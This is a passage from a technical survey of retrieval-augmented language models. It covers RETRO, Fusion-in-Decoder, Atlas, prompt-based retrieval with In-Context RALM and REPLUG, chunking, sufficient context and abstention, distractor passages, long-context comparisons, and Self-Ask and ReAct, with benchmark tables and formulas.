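Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, dispute the second conclusion. They rebuilt a RETRO model with 425 million parameters and a database of 52 billion tokens, then looked at individual tokens instead of whole chunks. Retrieval reduced the prediction error by 11% overall, with reductions ranging from 3% on Wikipedia to 42% on computer code. Almost all of the reduction came from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved text, and retrieval made predictions of other tokens slightly worse on balance. When a token completed a run of five that matched a retrieved passage, the error was 6% of the error for non-matching tokens.

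The two sets of results are compatible, because a shared phrase is not necessarily leakage. If a new article and an older document in the database both mention Ida Moll, copying her name from the older document is a legitimate use of retrieval. But if the database contained a near-copy of the article itself, the score would not measure performance on new text. Norlund and colleagues' finding is a good reason to doubt that RETRO combines retrieved ideas with its own knowledge in any deeper way, although their model was small and their database held about 2.5% as much text as the original.

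Copying also seems to be how RETRO learns to use retrieval. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) trained versions of a small RETRO model with different limits on how many tokens a neighbour could share with the chunk that retrieved it. Versions limited to fewer than 32 shared tokens barely benefited from retrieval. Versions with higher limits learned to use it and scored higher on Natural Questions when given relevant passages. Adding paraphrases of the chunk to its neighbours reduced the training data the models needed to reach their best performance by about 40%.

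### Factual accuracy in the replications

Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but they supported this only with sample texts. In one, RETRO was given a prompt about beavers and stayed on the subject, while the same model with retrieval turned off drifted to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos.

In a larger study, *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) trained RETRO and GPT-style models on the same text, at sizes up to 9.5 billion parameters. They tested factuality with 1.5-billion-parameter versions. The first two measures in the table compare generated text with reference documents, and TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while sampling picks at random among the more likely ones.

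| Measure | GPT | RETRO |
|---|---|---|
| Names missing from the references, greedy decoding (lower is better) | 39.9% | 37.4% |
| Names missing from the references, sampling (lower is better) | 52.4% | 52.1% |
| Sentences the references support, greedy decoding | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| Sentences the references support, sampling | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| TruthfulQA, correct choices | 23.4% | 24.8% |

RETRO did better on every measure, but only slightly, and with sampling there was hardly any difference. RAG had reduced BART's false replies in conversation much more. The tests are too different to compare exactly, but RAG searched with a message about a specific topic, which is more likely to find the necessary fact than a search for text similar to the last 50 words.

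The database also affects how often the model produces toxic text. RETRO had a 40% probability of doing so when it searched its pretraining text and 35% when it searched Wikipedia, compared with 37% for GPT. Borgeaud and colleagues also raise a privacy concern, since a model that can search its whole training set can copy personal information from it. An operator can, however, delete such documents from the database.

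### Fusion-in-Decoder

Unlike RETRO, Atlas uses Fusion-in-Decoder as its reader. Izacard and Grave (2020) introduced it in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. Fusion-in-Decoder is based on T5, which has an encoder that turns input text into vectors and a decoder that writes the output.

The system joins the question to each passage separately, and the encoder processes each pair on its own. The system then puts all the resulting vectors into one long sequence, and the decoder attends to the whole sequence as it writes the answer. With E for the encoder, D for the decoder and p̃ᵢ for the i-th passage joined to the question, the answer is

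a = D([E(p̃₁); … ; E(p̃ₙ)])

Encoding passages separately takes much less computation than encoding them together, because every token in the encoder attends to every other token in the same input. With 100 passages of 250 tokens, encoding them together would require 25,000² = 625 million comparisons per layer, while encoding them separately requires 100 × 250² = 6.25 million. This makes it practical to use many passages. The decoder can still combine facts from different passages, which BART could not do in the original RAG model.

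Fusion-in-Decoder, with 770 million parameters and 100 passages retrieved by DPR, scored 51.4 on Natural Questions and 67.6 on TriviaQA, about 7 and 11 points above RAG-Sequence. Its accuracy kept rising up to 100 passages, gaining 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA between 10 and 100. Reader models that copy their answers from a passage mostly peaked at 10 to 20 passages.

### How Atlas trains its retriever

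Fusion-in-Decoder used DPR's retriever unchanged. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) trained a Fusion-in-Decoder reader and a dense retriever together. The retriever started from Contriever, which had learned from unlabelled text, and the reader started from a T5 model pretrained in the ordinary way. The two then trained for 10,000 more steps on filling gaps in text, using 20 retrieved passages. The search query is the text with gaps during this training and the question in later use. Atlas is therefore a single-shot system, although it gets much more training with passages than RAG.

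As in RAG, the signal that trains the retriever comes from the reader. The team compared four such signals:

- attention distillation, which uses the amount of attention the decoder gives each passage
- EMDR², which, like RAG's training, raises the weighted average probability of the right answer
- perplexity distillation, which uses the probability of the right answer given each passage alone
- leave-one-out perplexity distillation, which uses the drop in the answer's probability when one passage is missing.

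They chose perplexity distillation. For a question q with right answer a and retrieved passages d₁ to d_K, it calculates two sets of shares, each adding up to 1:

target: p_k = p_LM(a | d_k, q) / Σᵢ p_LM(a | dᵢ, q)

retriever: r_k = e^(s_k/θ) / Σᵢ e^(sᵢ/θ)

Here s_k is the retriever's score for passage k, and θ is a constant, the temperature, that controls how sharply the shares favour the top score. Training minimizes the distance between the two sets, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

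loss = Σ_k p_k × ln(p_k / r_k)

This example uses the question "Who designed the Halden bridge?" and the three passages from the earlier example. Passage A says that Ida Moll drew the plans, B is about another bridge, and C is about the Halden bridge club. The retriever scores are the dot products from that example, θ is 1, and the reader's probabilities are invented.

| Passage | Retriever score | Retriever's share | Probability of "Ida Moll" given the passage | Target share | Target minus retriever's share |
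|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.39 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.26 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.13 |

The retriever already ranks A first, but only narrowly. The loss is 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.41) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.36) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.23), or about 0.32. Training changes each score in proportion to the last column, so A's score rises and the others fall. B's falls faster because its current share is further above its target.

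The EMDR² loss is lowest when the retriever puts all its weight on the single passage that makes the answer most probable. Perplexity distillation uses a softer target distribution, in which two equally useful passages get equal weight.

The signal used to train Atlas's retriever mattered less than pretraining the model with retrieved passages. Izacard and colleagues compared 3-billion-parameter versions of Atlas on three tasks, with 64 training examples for each. The average score was 26.5 without retrieval and 30.0 with retrieval added only at fine-tuning. Pretraining with passages from a frozen retriever raised it to 42.2, and also training the retriever, with perplexity distillation, raised it to 45.7. With 1,024 examples, the frozen retriever did as well as the trained ones. They concluded that joint pretraining mainly affects the reader, which learns to find and combine information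 in passages.

Because Atlas trains its passage encoder, it needs regular index rebuilds, as REALM did. The Atlas paper estimates the extra computation as N / (100 × B × K × R), where N is the number of passages in the index, B the number of examples per step, K the number of passages per example and R the number of steps between rebuilds. With 37 million Wikipedia passages, 64 examples, 20 passages and a rebuild every 1,000 steps, rebuilding adds about 30% more computation.

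### Atlas on questions, dates and exams

The largest Atlas model has 11 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only 64 examples from Natural Questions, it scored an EM of 42.4. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 39.6 without retrieval, with its examples in the prompt. Fine-tuned on the full training set, Atlas scored 60.4. On KILT's version of HotpotQA, still with a single search, Atlas scored 50.6, which was nearly double the original RAG model's score but well short of the 61.3 Atlas reached on KILT's version of Natural Questions.

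The team also repeated RAG's index-swapping test on a larger scale. They chose questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott plays for (Arsenal in 2017, Everton in 2020). They fine-tuned Atlas on 248 questions with 2017 answers, then tested it on 806 others with a Wikipedia index from each year.

| Index | Matches the 2017 answer | Matches the 2020 answer |
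|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 57.7% | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 10.2% | 53.1% |

T5 without retrieval, fine-tuned on the same questions, got 12.1% of the 2017 answers right. Atlas's answers changed with the index even though it was fine-tuned on answers from 2017. It still got more than 40% of the questions wrong with either index.

A newer index can lower a benchmark score even if the answers are just as accurate, because the reference answers can go out of date. In Natural Questions, the reference answer to "when did ireland last beat england at twickenham" is 2018, but Ireland won there again in 2022. Fully trained Atlas scored 64.0 on this benchmark with a Wikipedia copy from December 2018, close to when Google collected the questions, and 59.6 with a copy from December 2021.

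Atlas did worse on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. With five examples per subject, it scored 47.9%, ahead of GPT-3 at 43.9% but far behind Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and no retrieval, at 67.5%. Retrieval did help. In a simpler version of the test, Atlas scored 43.4%, compared with 36.1% for a T5 model of the same size. But many exam questions require reasoning that no passage supplies. For a version of Atlas trained on all subjects together, the text of the right option appeared in the top 25 passages for only 30% of questions. Izacard and colleagues read the passages for 50 questions that this version had answered correctly. In 26% of cases a passage plainly contained everything needed, in 44% the passages helped partly, and in 28% they gave no obvious help.

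In the remaining 2%, the passage contained the exam question and its answer. Because people can inspect what Atlas retrieves, the team could estimate the leakage. About 2.8% of the MMLU questions appeared nearly word for word in the web part of the index, and when the team blocked the suspect passages, the score fell from 56.4% to 55.8%. A model without retrieval may also have memorized leaked questions, but its developers have no simple way to block them.

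### Why most later systems use ordinary models

RETRO's encoder and Atlas's fused decoder are both specialized ways to feed passages into the model. Two experiments suggest that putting the passages in the prompt as ordinary text works about as well.

Wang and colleagues' RETRO scored 40.9 on Natural Questions when the passages went only through the encoder, as in the original design. When they put the best passage at the start of the main model's input and left the rest in the encoder, the score rose to 54.1. A plain GPT model, fine-tuned with the top passages in its input, scored 50.9. A model without retrieval scored 36.1, so most of RETRO's advantage over it was available without special layers. Pretraining with retrieval added about 3 points and took about 25% more computing time.

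The other experiment used a much larger model. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *InstructRetro*, took a GPT model with 43 billion parameters, added RETRO's layers and continued pretraining on another 100 billion tokens, this time with retrieval. They then trained the model to follow instructions and tested it on questions with the passages in the prompt. The table gives EM on Natural Questions, a dataset not used in training.

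| Model, with five passages in the prompt | EM |
|---|---|
| GPT 43B, no retrieval in pretraining | 37.0 |
| InstructRetro, encoder on | 38.6 |
| InstructRetro, encoder off | 38.9 |

Turning the encoder off made no difference. The comparison slightly disadvantages the encoder, which was also off during instruction training, but it shows that a model can keep the benefits of pretraining with retrieval when the encoder is no longer used. Across eight reading and question-answering datasets, the version without the encoder did 7% better on average than the GPT model, in relative terms.

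The retrieval models of 2021 and 2022 were also at a disadvantage because they had around 10 billion parameters and no instruction training, while ordinary models were growing to hundreds of billions of parameters. On Natural Questions, without training on it, the original RETRO scored 8.9 and Atlas 26.7. Llama 2, an ordinary model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, scored 37.7 with passages in its prompt. A developer who puts passages in the prompt can replace the model, the retriever or the index separately, but RETRO's layers have to be trained into each new model.

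Research on special routes for retrieved text continues on a smaller scale. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) describes a decoder that attends to passages encoded in advance, as RETRO's does, but also uses the model's own attention to find them. The researchers taught it to search by training only 64 special tokens and a set of weights, about 164,000 parameters in all.

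## Putting passages in the prompt of an unmodified model

Most RAG systems now put the retrieved passages into the prompt as ordinary text. The passages are read by a general-purpose language model with frozen weights, so the method also works with models available only through an API, which gives no access to the weights. The system searches once with the user's question, and the model answers from a prompt containing an instruction, the top k passages and the question. RETRO and Atlas needed extra training to use passages, but two research systems from early 2023, In-Context RALM and REPLUG, showed that large models could use them without it.

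### In-Context RALM and REPLUG

Ram, Levine and colleagues (*In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, 2023) placed one retrieved passage in front of the text that a model was continuing and searched again after every four tokens. With this method, Meta's OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters predicted text on Wikitext-103 as well as the 66-billion-parameter OPT did without retrieval. BM25 worked better than the three dense retrievers they tried.

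For each question, the team searched once with DPR and put the top two passages in the prompt of LLaMA, another Meta model, without worked examples. The table gives exact-match scores.

| LLaMA model | Natural Questions, no passages | Natural Questions, two passages | TriviaQA, no passages | TriviaQA, two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.3 | 28.0 | 47.5 | 56.0 |
| 13 billion | 12.0 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
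| 33 billion | 13.7 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 62.7 |

On Natural Questions, adding two passages to the prompt improved scores far more than using a model almost five times as large. The scores are still well below the 51.4 of Fusion-in-Decoder, which was trained on the dataset. Part of that gap is probably due to wording, since a model not trained on the dataset has not learned how short the reference answers are.

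Language models of the time could read only a few thousand tokens at once, which limited the number of passages. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, avoided the limit by running the model once per passage and averaging the probabilities it gave to each possible next token:

p(y | x, D) = sum over d in D of λ(d, x) × p(y | d, x)

λ(d, x) = e^s(d, x) / (sum of e^s over the passages in D)

Here x is the input, y the next token, D the set of retrieved passages and s the cosine similarity between the vectors for a passage and the input. RAG-Token averages in the same way, but REPLUG does not change the reader. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the weights are nearly equal and a poor passage counts almost as much as a good one. For example, similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 give weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

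With ten passages, REPLUG raised the score of Codex, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, from 40.6 to 44.7 on Natural Questions. Training the retriever on the frozen model's predictions, much as Atlas does, raised it to 45.5. In an earlier test, Codex scored 44.2 with ten passages joined in a single prompt. Reading the passages separately therefore gained half a point, but it took ten runs of the model and kept it from combining facts across passages. Once models could read longer prompts, there was little reason to read passages separately.

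### From document to prompt

A developer first cuts the documents into passages, usually called chunks. Ram and colleagues used chunks of 100 words without overlap. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), a study of questions about credit card agreements, used chunks of 900 tokens with an overlap of 160. Overlap helps when a cut falls between a rule and its exception. A short chunk gives the retriever a specific text to match but may lose its meaning without the surrounding text. For example, "She was born in Aarhus" doesn't identify who was born there if Ida Moll's name is in the previous chunk. A long chunk keeps more context, but its single vector has to represent several topics.

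Chunking can also separate a passage from information about its document. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* that a question about a paper by "Smith et al." is hard to match to the right paragraph, because most of the paper's paragraphs do not contain its authors' names.

The credit card system then retrieves the 30 best chunks by BM25 and the 30 best by dense vectors. It merges the two lists with a weight of 0.55 on the dense scores and puts only eight chunks in the prompt.

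A re-ranker can improve the choice of those few, but it reads the query together with each passage, which is slow, so developers apply it only to a short list of candidates. Ram and colleagues built two re-rankers for the top 16 passages from BM25. The first needs no training. It places each candidate before the last 16 tokens of the existing text and picks the one that makes those tokens most probable according to a language model. The second is a small classifier trained to predict which passage will help with the tokens to come.

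With the smallest GPT-2 model, perplexity on Wikitext-103 was 37.5 without retrieval and 29.6 with the passage BM25 ranked first. The untrained re-ranker lowered it to 28.6 and the trained one to 26.8. The smallest GPT-2 selected passages for the largest almost as well as the largest did for itself, so a re-ranker can be much smaller than the model that reads the passages.

Finally, the system writes the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues instruct the model to answer only from the supplied text, list the line numbers it used, and answer "NA" if the text does not contain the answer. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, asking for line numbers raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points, but did not improve the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

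### When the needed passage is missing

*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) breaks success through retrieval into two probabilities:

P(right answer) = P(the retriever finds the right passages) × P(the model answers correctly from them)

If the retriever finds the right passage for 80% of questions and the model reads it correctly 90% of the time, the system answers 72% correctly. A model that already knew the answers to 75% of the questions would do worse with retrieval than without it.

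The probability that retrieval returns all the needed text falls sharply when a question needs several passages. Banerjee and colleagues used MultiHop-RAG, whose questions each need two to four facts from different news articles. They split its 609 articles into 256-token chunks and retrieved the top ten for each question. These contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but every needed fact for only 19%.

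On a sample of 50 of these questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from the ten chunks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. When the prompt contained all the needed articles and 20 others, the three models scored 86%, 82% and 78%. *IRB* (2026) also found that all the models it tested did well when the top five results included every needed document.

### Sufficient context

A wrong answer may come from a bad search or from the model misreading the retrieved text. To tell these apart, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies each question and its retrieved text, or context, by whether the context is sufficient. It is sufficient if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it.

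For the question "In which country was the designer of the Halden bridge born?", a passage saying that Ida Moll drew the plans is relevant but insufficient. If a second passage says that Moll was born in Aarhus, Denmark, the two together are sufficient. If it says instead that her mother was born there, they are insufficient, because the reader would have to assume that Moll was too. Context that supports conflicting answers is also insufficient unless it gives a way to choose between them.

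The definition does not require the answer to be true. The 2015 guidebook page is sufficient context for the question of whether cars can cross the Halden bridge, even though its answer is out of date. A system can therefore check sufficiency before it answers, without being given the right answer.

Joren and colleagues automated the check with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They prompted it to write down the smaller questions that lead to the answer, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, then answer them and output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. Its outputs matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the retrieved text contained the reference answer.

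The next table shows how five models did on the human-labelled cases, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
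| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

When the context was insufficient, the models gave a wrong answer in 15% to 40% of cases, though they abstained in at least half. Better retrieval would not remove every error, because most of the models were also wrong in more than 10% of cases where the context was sufficient.

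Insufficient context is common in standard benchmarks. The automatic rater classified the context as insufficient for 55.4% of a sample of MuSiQue questions, even though that dataset supplies the paragraphs. Across the benchmarks, the strongest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these correct answers came from the models' parametric memory. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or cases where a passage supplied one missing fact and parametric memory supplied the rest. *Decide Then Retrieve* assumes that models never answer correctly when the context is insufficient, so its formula underestimates accuracy.

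Adding passages can also make a model less willing to abstain. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and 18.6% with it. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may raise a model's confidence. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second group contains only questions for which retrieval fell short, which are probably harder, so the added text may not explain the whole increase.

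Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would throw away many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a logistic regression to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the language model's estimate of its confidence. The system abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. On HotpotQA, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, its answers were more than 5 percentage points more accurate with this method than with confidence alone. The method gave no benefit for Gemma on MuSiQue, where accuracy was only 18.4%. A system can also use the sufficiency check to decide when to search again, as Google's later search loop does.

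Training a model to abstain was less successful. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 MuSiQue examples after replacing one answer in five with "I don't know". The model abstained on 11.8% of questions before fine-tuning and at most 2.2% afterwards, while its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

Newer models abstain more reliably, but they don't always do so. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the supplied passage does not answer. Leading commercial models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of these questions anyway, and open-weight models without extra training answered 28.9% to 51.1%.

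### Distractors and the choice of k

The simplest way to find a missing passage is to retrieve more passages. Suppose the passage about the Halden bridge's designer ranks second and Moll's biography ranks ninth. With k = 3, the prompt contains one of the two needed passages, so recall is 0.5. With k = 10, recall is 1, but the prompt also contains eight passages that do not help.

These distractors can change a model's correct answer to a wrong one. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly without any passage. They then added a passage with a true statement about the wrong year, place or person, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 for a question about the start of 2015. The models switched to the wrong answer suggested by the passage in 29.3% of cases.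 The rate was 72.8% for OLMo 2 and averaged 20.6% for the other five.

When the prompt also included the correct passage, the rate fell to 0.9%. This suggests that distractors do most harm when the needed passage is missing. However, each test passage was a single claim that explicitly stated its year or place, and real passages are seldom so clear. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes cases where a distractor leads to a wrong answer even though the correct passage is present, and where putting the best passages first does not help.

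Because of this trade-off, accuracy often rises with k and then falls. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) found the best results at k = 3 for questions on materials science and at k = 5 in another specialist field. Fusion-in-Decoder, by contrast, kept improving up to 100 passages, probably because it was trained on sets of that size. Position also matters. According to *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), models attend less to a relevant passage buried among many others, a problem called "lost in the middle".

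No single k suits every question. Banerjee and colleagues hid facts in long texts and measured how much text a retriever had to return to include every fact needed for a two-hop question. It had to return 1,900 characters from a text of 10,000 characters, and more than 202,000 from a text of a million. Re-ranking helps because the system can retrieve many passages and give the model only the highest-ranked ones, but it cannot recover a passage that the first search missed.

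### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

Wang, Chu and colleagues also tested false passages. They attached the same wrong answer to the right year, place or person, so the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. The models switched to the wrong answer in 75.4% of cases, and in 21.0% when the prompt also contained the correct passage. With both passages in the prompt, they gave the wrong answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. A false passage may therefore do more damage when a retriever ranks it first rather than second.

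Telling the models to use only passages that apply to the question, and to abstain if they are missing or in conflict, reduced these errors but also reduced correct answers. With only the true but inapplicable passage in the prompt, wrong choices fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0% because the models abstained so often. Even with only the correct passage, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

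Models do not always follow the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. In the first, from 2021, researchers swapped a name in an otherwise unchanged passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the second, from 2024, models followed fluently written false passages 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. It also cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible contradiction.

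*IRB*, by contrast, found that models that already knew the right answer mostly kept to it when retrieval returned wrong results, and that models trained to reason before answering were misled less often. The two findings may differ because a failed search usually returns irrelevant passages, while the conflict tests use passages written to contradict the model.

A model should follow a retrieved passage when the index is newer than the model, but not when the passage is false. It often has little beyond the passage's text to tell which is the case, especially if chunking has removed the date and source. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are hardest to persuade about facts that change often, which are the facts for which an up-to-date index is most useful.

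### Loading whole documents instead

The context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, has grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to between 128,000 and a million in some recent models, according to *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026). A developer with a small collection can now skip retrieval and put all the documents in the prompt.

Putting the whole document in the prompt usually gives somewhat better answers than putting in retrieved chunks. In the credit card study, the model's answers were within 0.2% of the correct figure for 75.5% of questions when it was given the whole agreement and 72.9% when it was given eight retrieved chunks. The chunks sometimes left out a condition or an exception from another part of the agreement.

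Banerjee and colleagues compared the two methods on questions about research papers. Each question came with 11 papers and identified the right one by an author's name or a few words of its title. The models read either all 11 papers or the top three paragraphs. In one version, the researchers put the paragraphs back under their paper's title and abstract and marked the gaps between them. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

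| Model | All 11 papers | Three paragraphs | Three paragraphs with titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 |

Every model did best with the full papers, and restoring the titles and abstracts closed part of the gap for four of the five. The table covers only 38 answerable questions, so a difference of 0.05 is about two questions, and three paragraphs is little text to retrieve. Many of the retrieval system's failures were refusals. It declined 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% when the models had the full papers.

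Long prompts cost more, and models can still miss facts in them. In the news-article test, the guaranteed articles and the 20 others added to them came to about 63,000 tokens per question, roughly 25 times as much text as ten chunks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash found and combined two planted facts at least 98% of the time in texts of up to a million characters, but the surrounding sentences were unrelated and easy to rule out. In a harder test, other models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often missed one of two facts.

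Many collections are also too large to load into the prompt, so a system still has to search them first. The 609 news articles contain 1.2 million tokens, and the Wikipedia index that DPR searches contains about 2 billion words.

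## Letting the model write its own searches: Self-Ask and ReAct

In October 2022, two teams tried to fix the weakness of a single search on multi-hop questions by letting the language model write the queries. Self-Ask has the model break a question into smaller follow-up questions, which a search engine can answer one at a time. ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") has the model write a short reasoning step and then choose whether to search, read further or answer. Both methods rely on prompting, using a few worked examples to show the model the format without changing its weights.

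### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues, who developed Self-Ask, began by measuring a weakness of models that work without any search. Suppose a model knows that Ida Moll designed the Halden bridge and that Moll was born in Denmark. It may still fail when someone asks in which country the bridge's designer was born. Press and colleagues named the share of such failures the compositionality gap:

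gap = (questions with every part right but the whole wrong) / (questions with every part right)

If a model answers both parts of 200 two-hop questions correctly but gets only 120 of the full questions right, its gap is the share of full questions it missed, 80/200, or 40%. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that the gap did not shrink as models in the GPT-3 family grew, because accuracy on single facts improved faster than accuracy on two-hop questions.

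Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again on newer models. They used four tasks with 100 examples each: finding the birth year of a book's author, naming the capital of the country a park is in, translating the opposite of an English word into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

| Comparison | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
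|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini, which reasons before answering | 49% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering | 41% | 31% |

Increasing the size of these models helped, which was not true of GPT-3, but the gains diminished, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. Only two of the four tasks depend on facts about the world, so the percentages are only a rough guide to multi-hop question answering.

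This measure can overstate the gap, because a model may get a single fact right once by luck and then miss it inside a longer question. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a question only if the model gave the right answer for each fact under several phrasings. On questions about historical dates, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters knew the facts about equally well, at 88% to 90%, yet they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-fact questions that passed this filter. Each rate rests on 25 questions or fewer, but the difference between 0% and 47% is too large to dismiss. Letting the models write a chain of thought cut such failures to between a third and a fifth of their previous level.

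Placing the facts in the prompt also helps. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models, with reasoning switched off, on chains of Wikidata facts that each model could recall one by one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models completed 37% to 64% of the two-hop chains from memory, and all of them when the prompt listed the facts, even though the researchers had changed the names and mixed in 16 decoy chains. At six hops, however, Kimi completed only 29% with the facts in the prompt, and the other two did no better than chance. Retrieving the right passages may therefore be enough for a short chain, but a long one may also need written reasoning.

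The best models can now answer some two-hop questions without searching or writing out intermediate steps. One such question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly.

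### Self-Ask

Self-Ask makes the model write out the intermediate question, which also gives a search engine something specific to look up. For the Halden question, it would work as follows.

1. The model writes a follow-up question: "Who designed the Halden bridge?"
2. A program sends it to a search engine and adds the result, "Ida Moll", to the text.
3. The model reads the result and writes the next follow-up: "In which country was Ida Moll born?" The program searches again.
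4. When the model has no more follow-ups, it writes the final answer.

The second query contains Moll's name, so the search can find the biography. Self-Ask can also run without a search engine, with the model answering its own follow-ups from parametric memory. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, the approach scored a few percentage points above ordinary chain of thought on three multi-hop benchmarks.

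### ReAct

Self-Ask follows one pattern, a question and then an answer, until it finishes. ReAct gives the model more freedom. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, describe a model that solves a task by taking actions and reading what comes back. Before its t-th action, the model has in its prompt the context

c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

where each a is an action and each o an observation, such as the text that a search returned. Normally the model picks its next action from a fixed set A. ReAct enlarges the set:

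Â = A ∪ L

L is the set of all possible pieces of text. An action from L is a "thought". It brings back no observation and only adds text to the context, which can influence the next action. A thought can split the question into steps, pull a fact out of an observation, or propose a different search after one that failed.

For questions, the set A contains three actions on Wikipedia:

- search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the page with that name, or five similar page names if no such page exists
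- lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the find function in a browser
- finish[answer] ends the task with an answer.

These tools are much weaker than BM25 or a dense retriever, because the model has to know or guess the name of the page. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose them to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to make the model find the right page by reasoning.

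The HotpotQA prompt contained six solved examples that the researchers wrote by hand. One of them, paraphrased in the table, asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (a period of mountain building) extends into.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area first, then its elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | An episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
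| 2 | The text does not mention the eastern sector | lookup[eastern sector] | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Now find the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name refers to two different regions |
| 4 | The one in the United States is needed | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That is the answer | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

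The question doesn't mention the High Plains, so a single search using the question's words could easily miss the page with the elevation. Step 4 also corrects a search that went wrong. A reader can check whether each fact came from Wikipedia or from the model, which is harder with a plain chain of thought.

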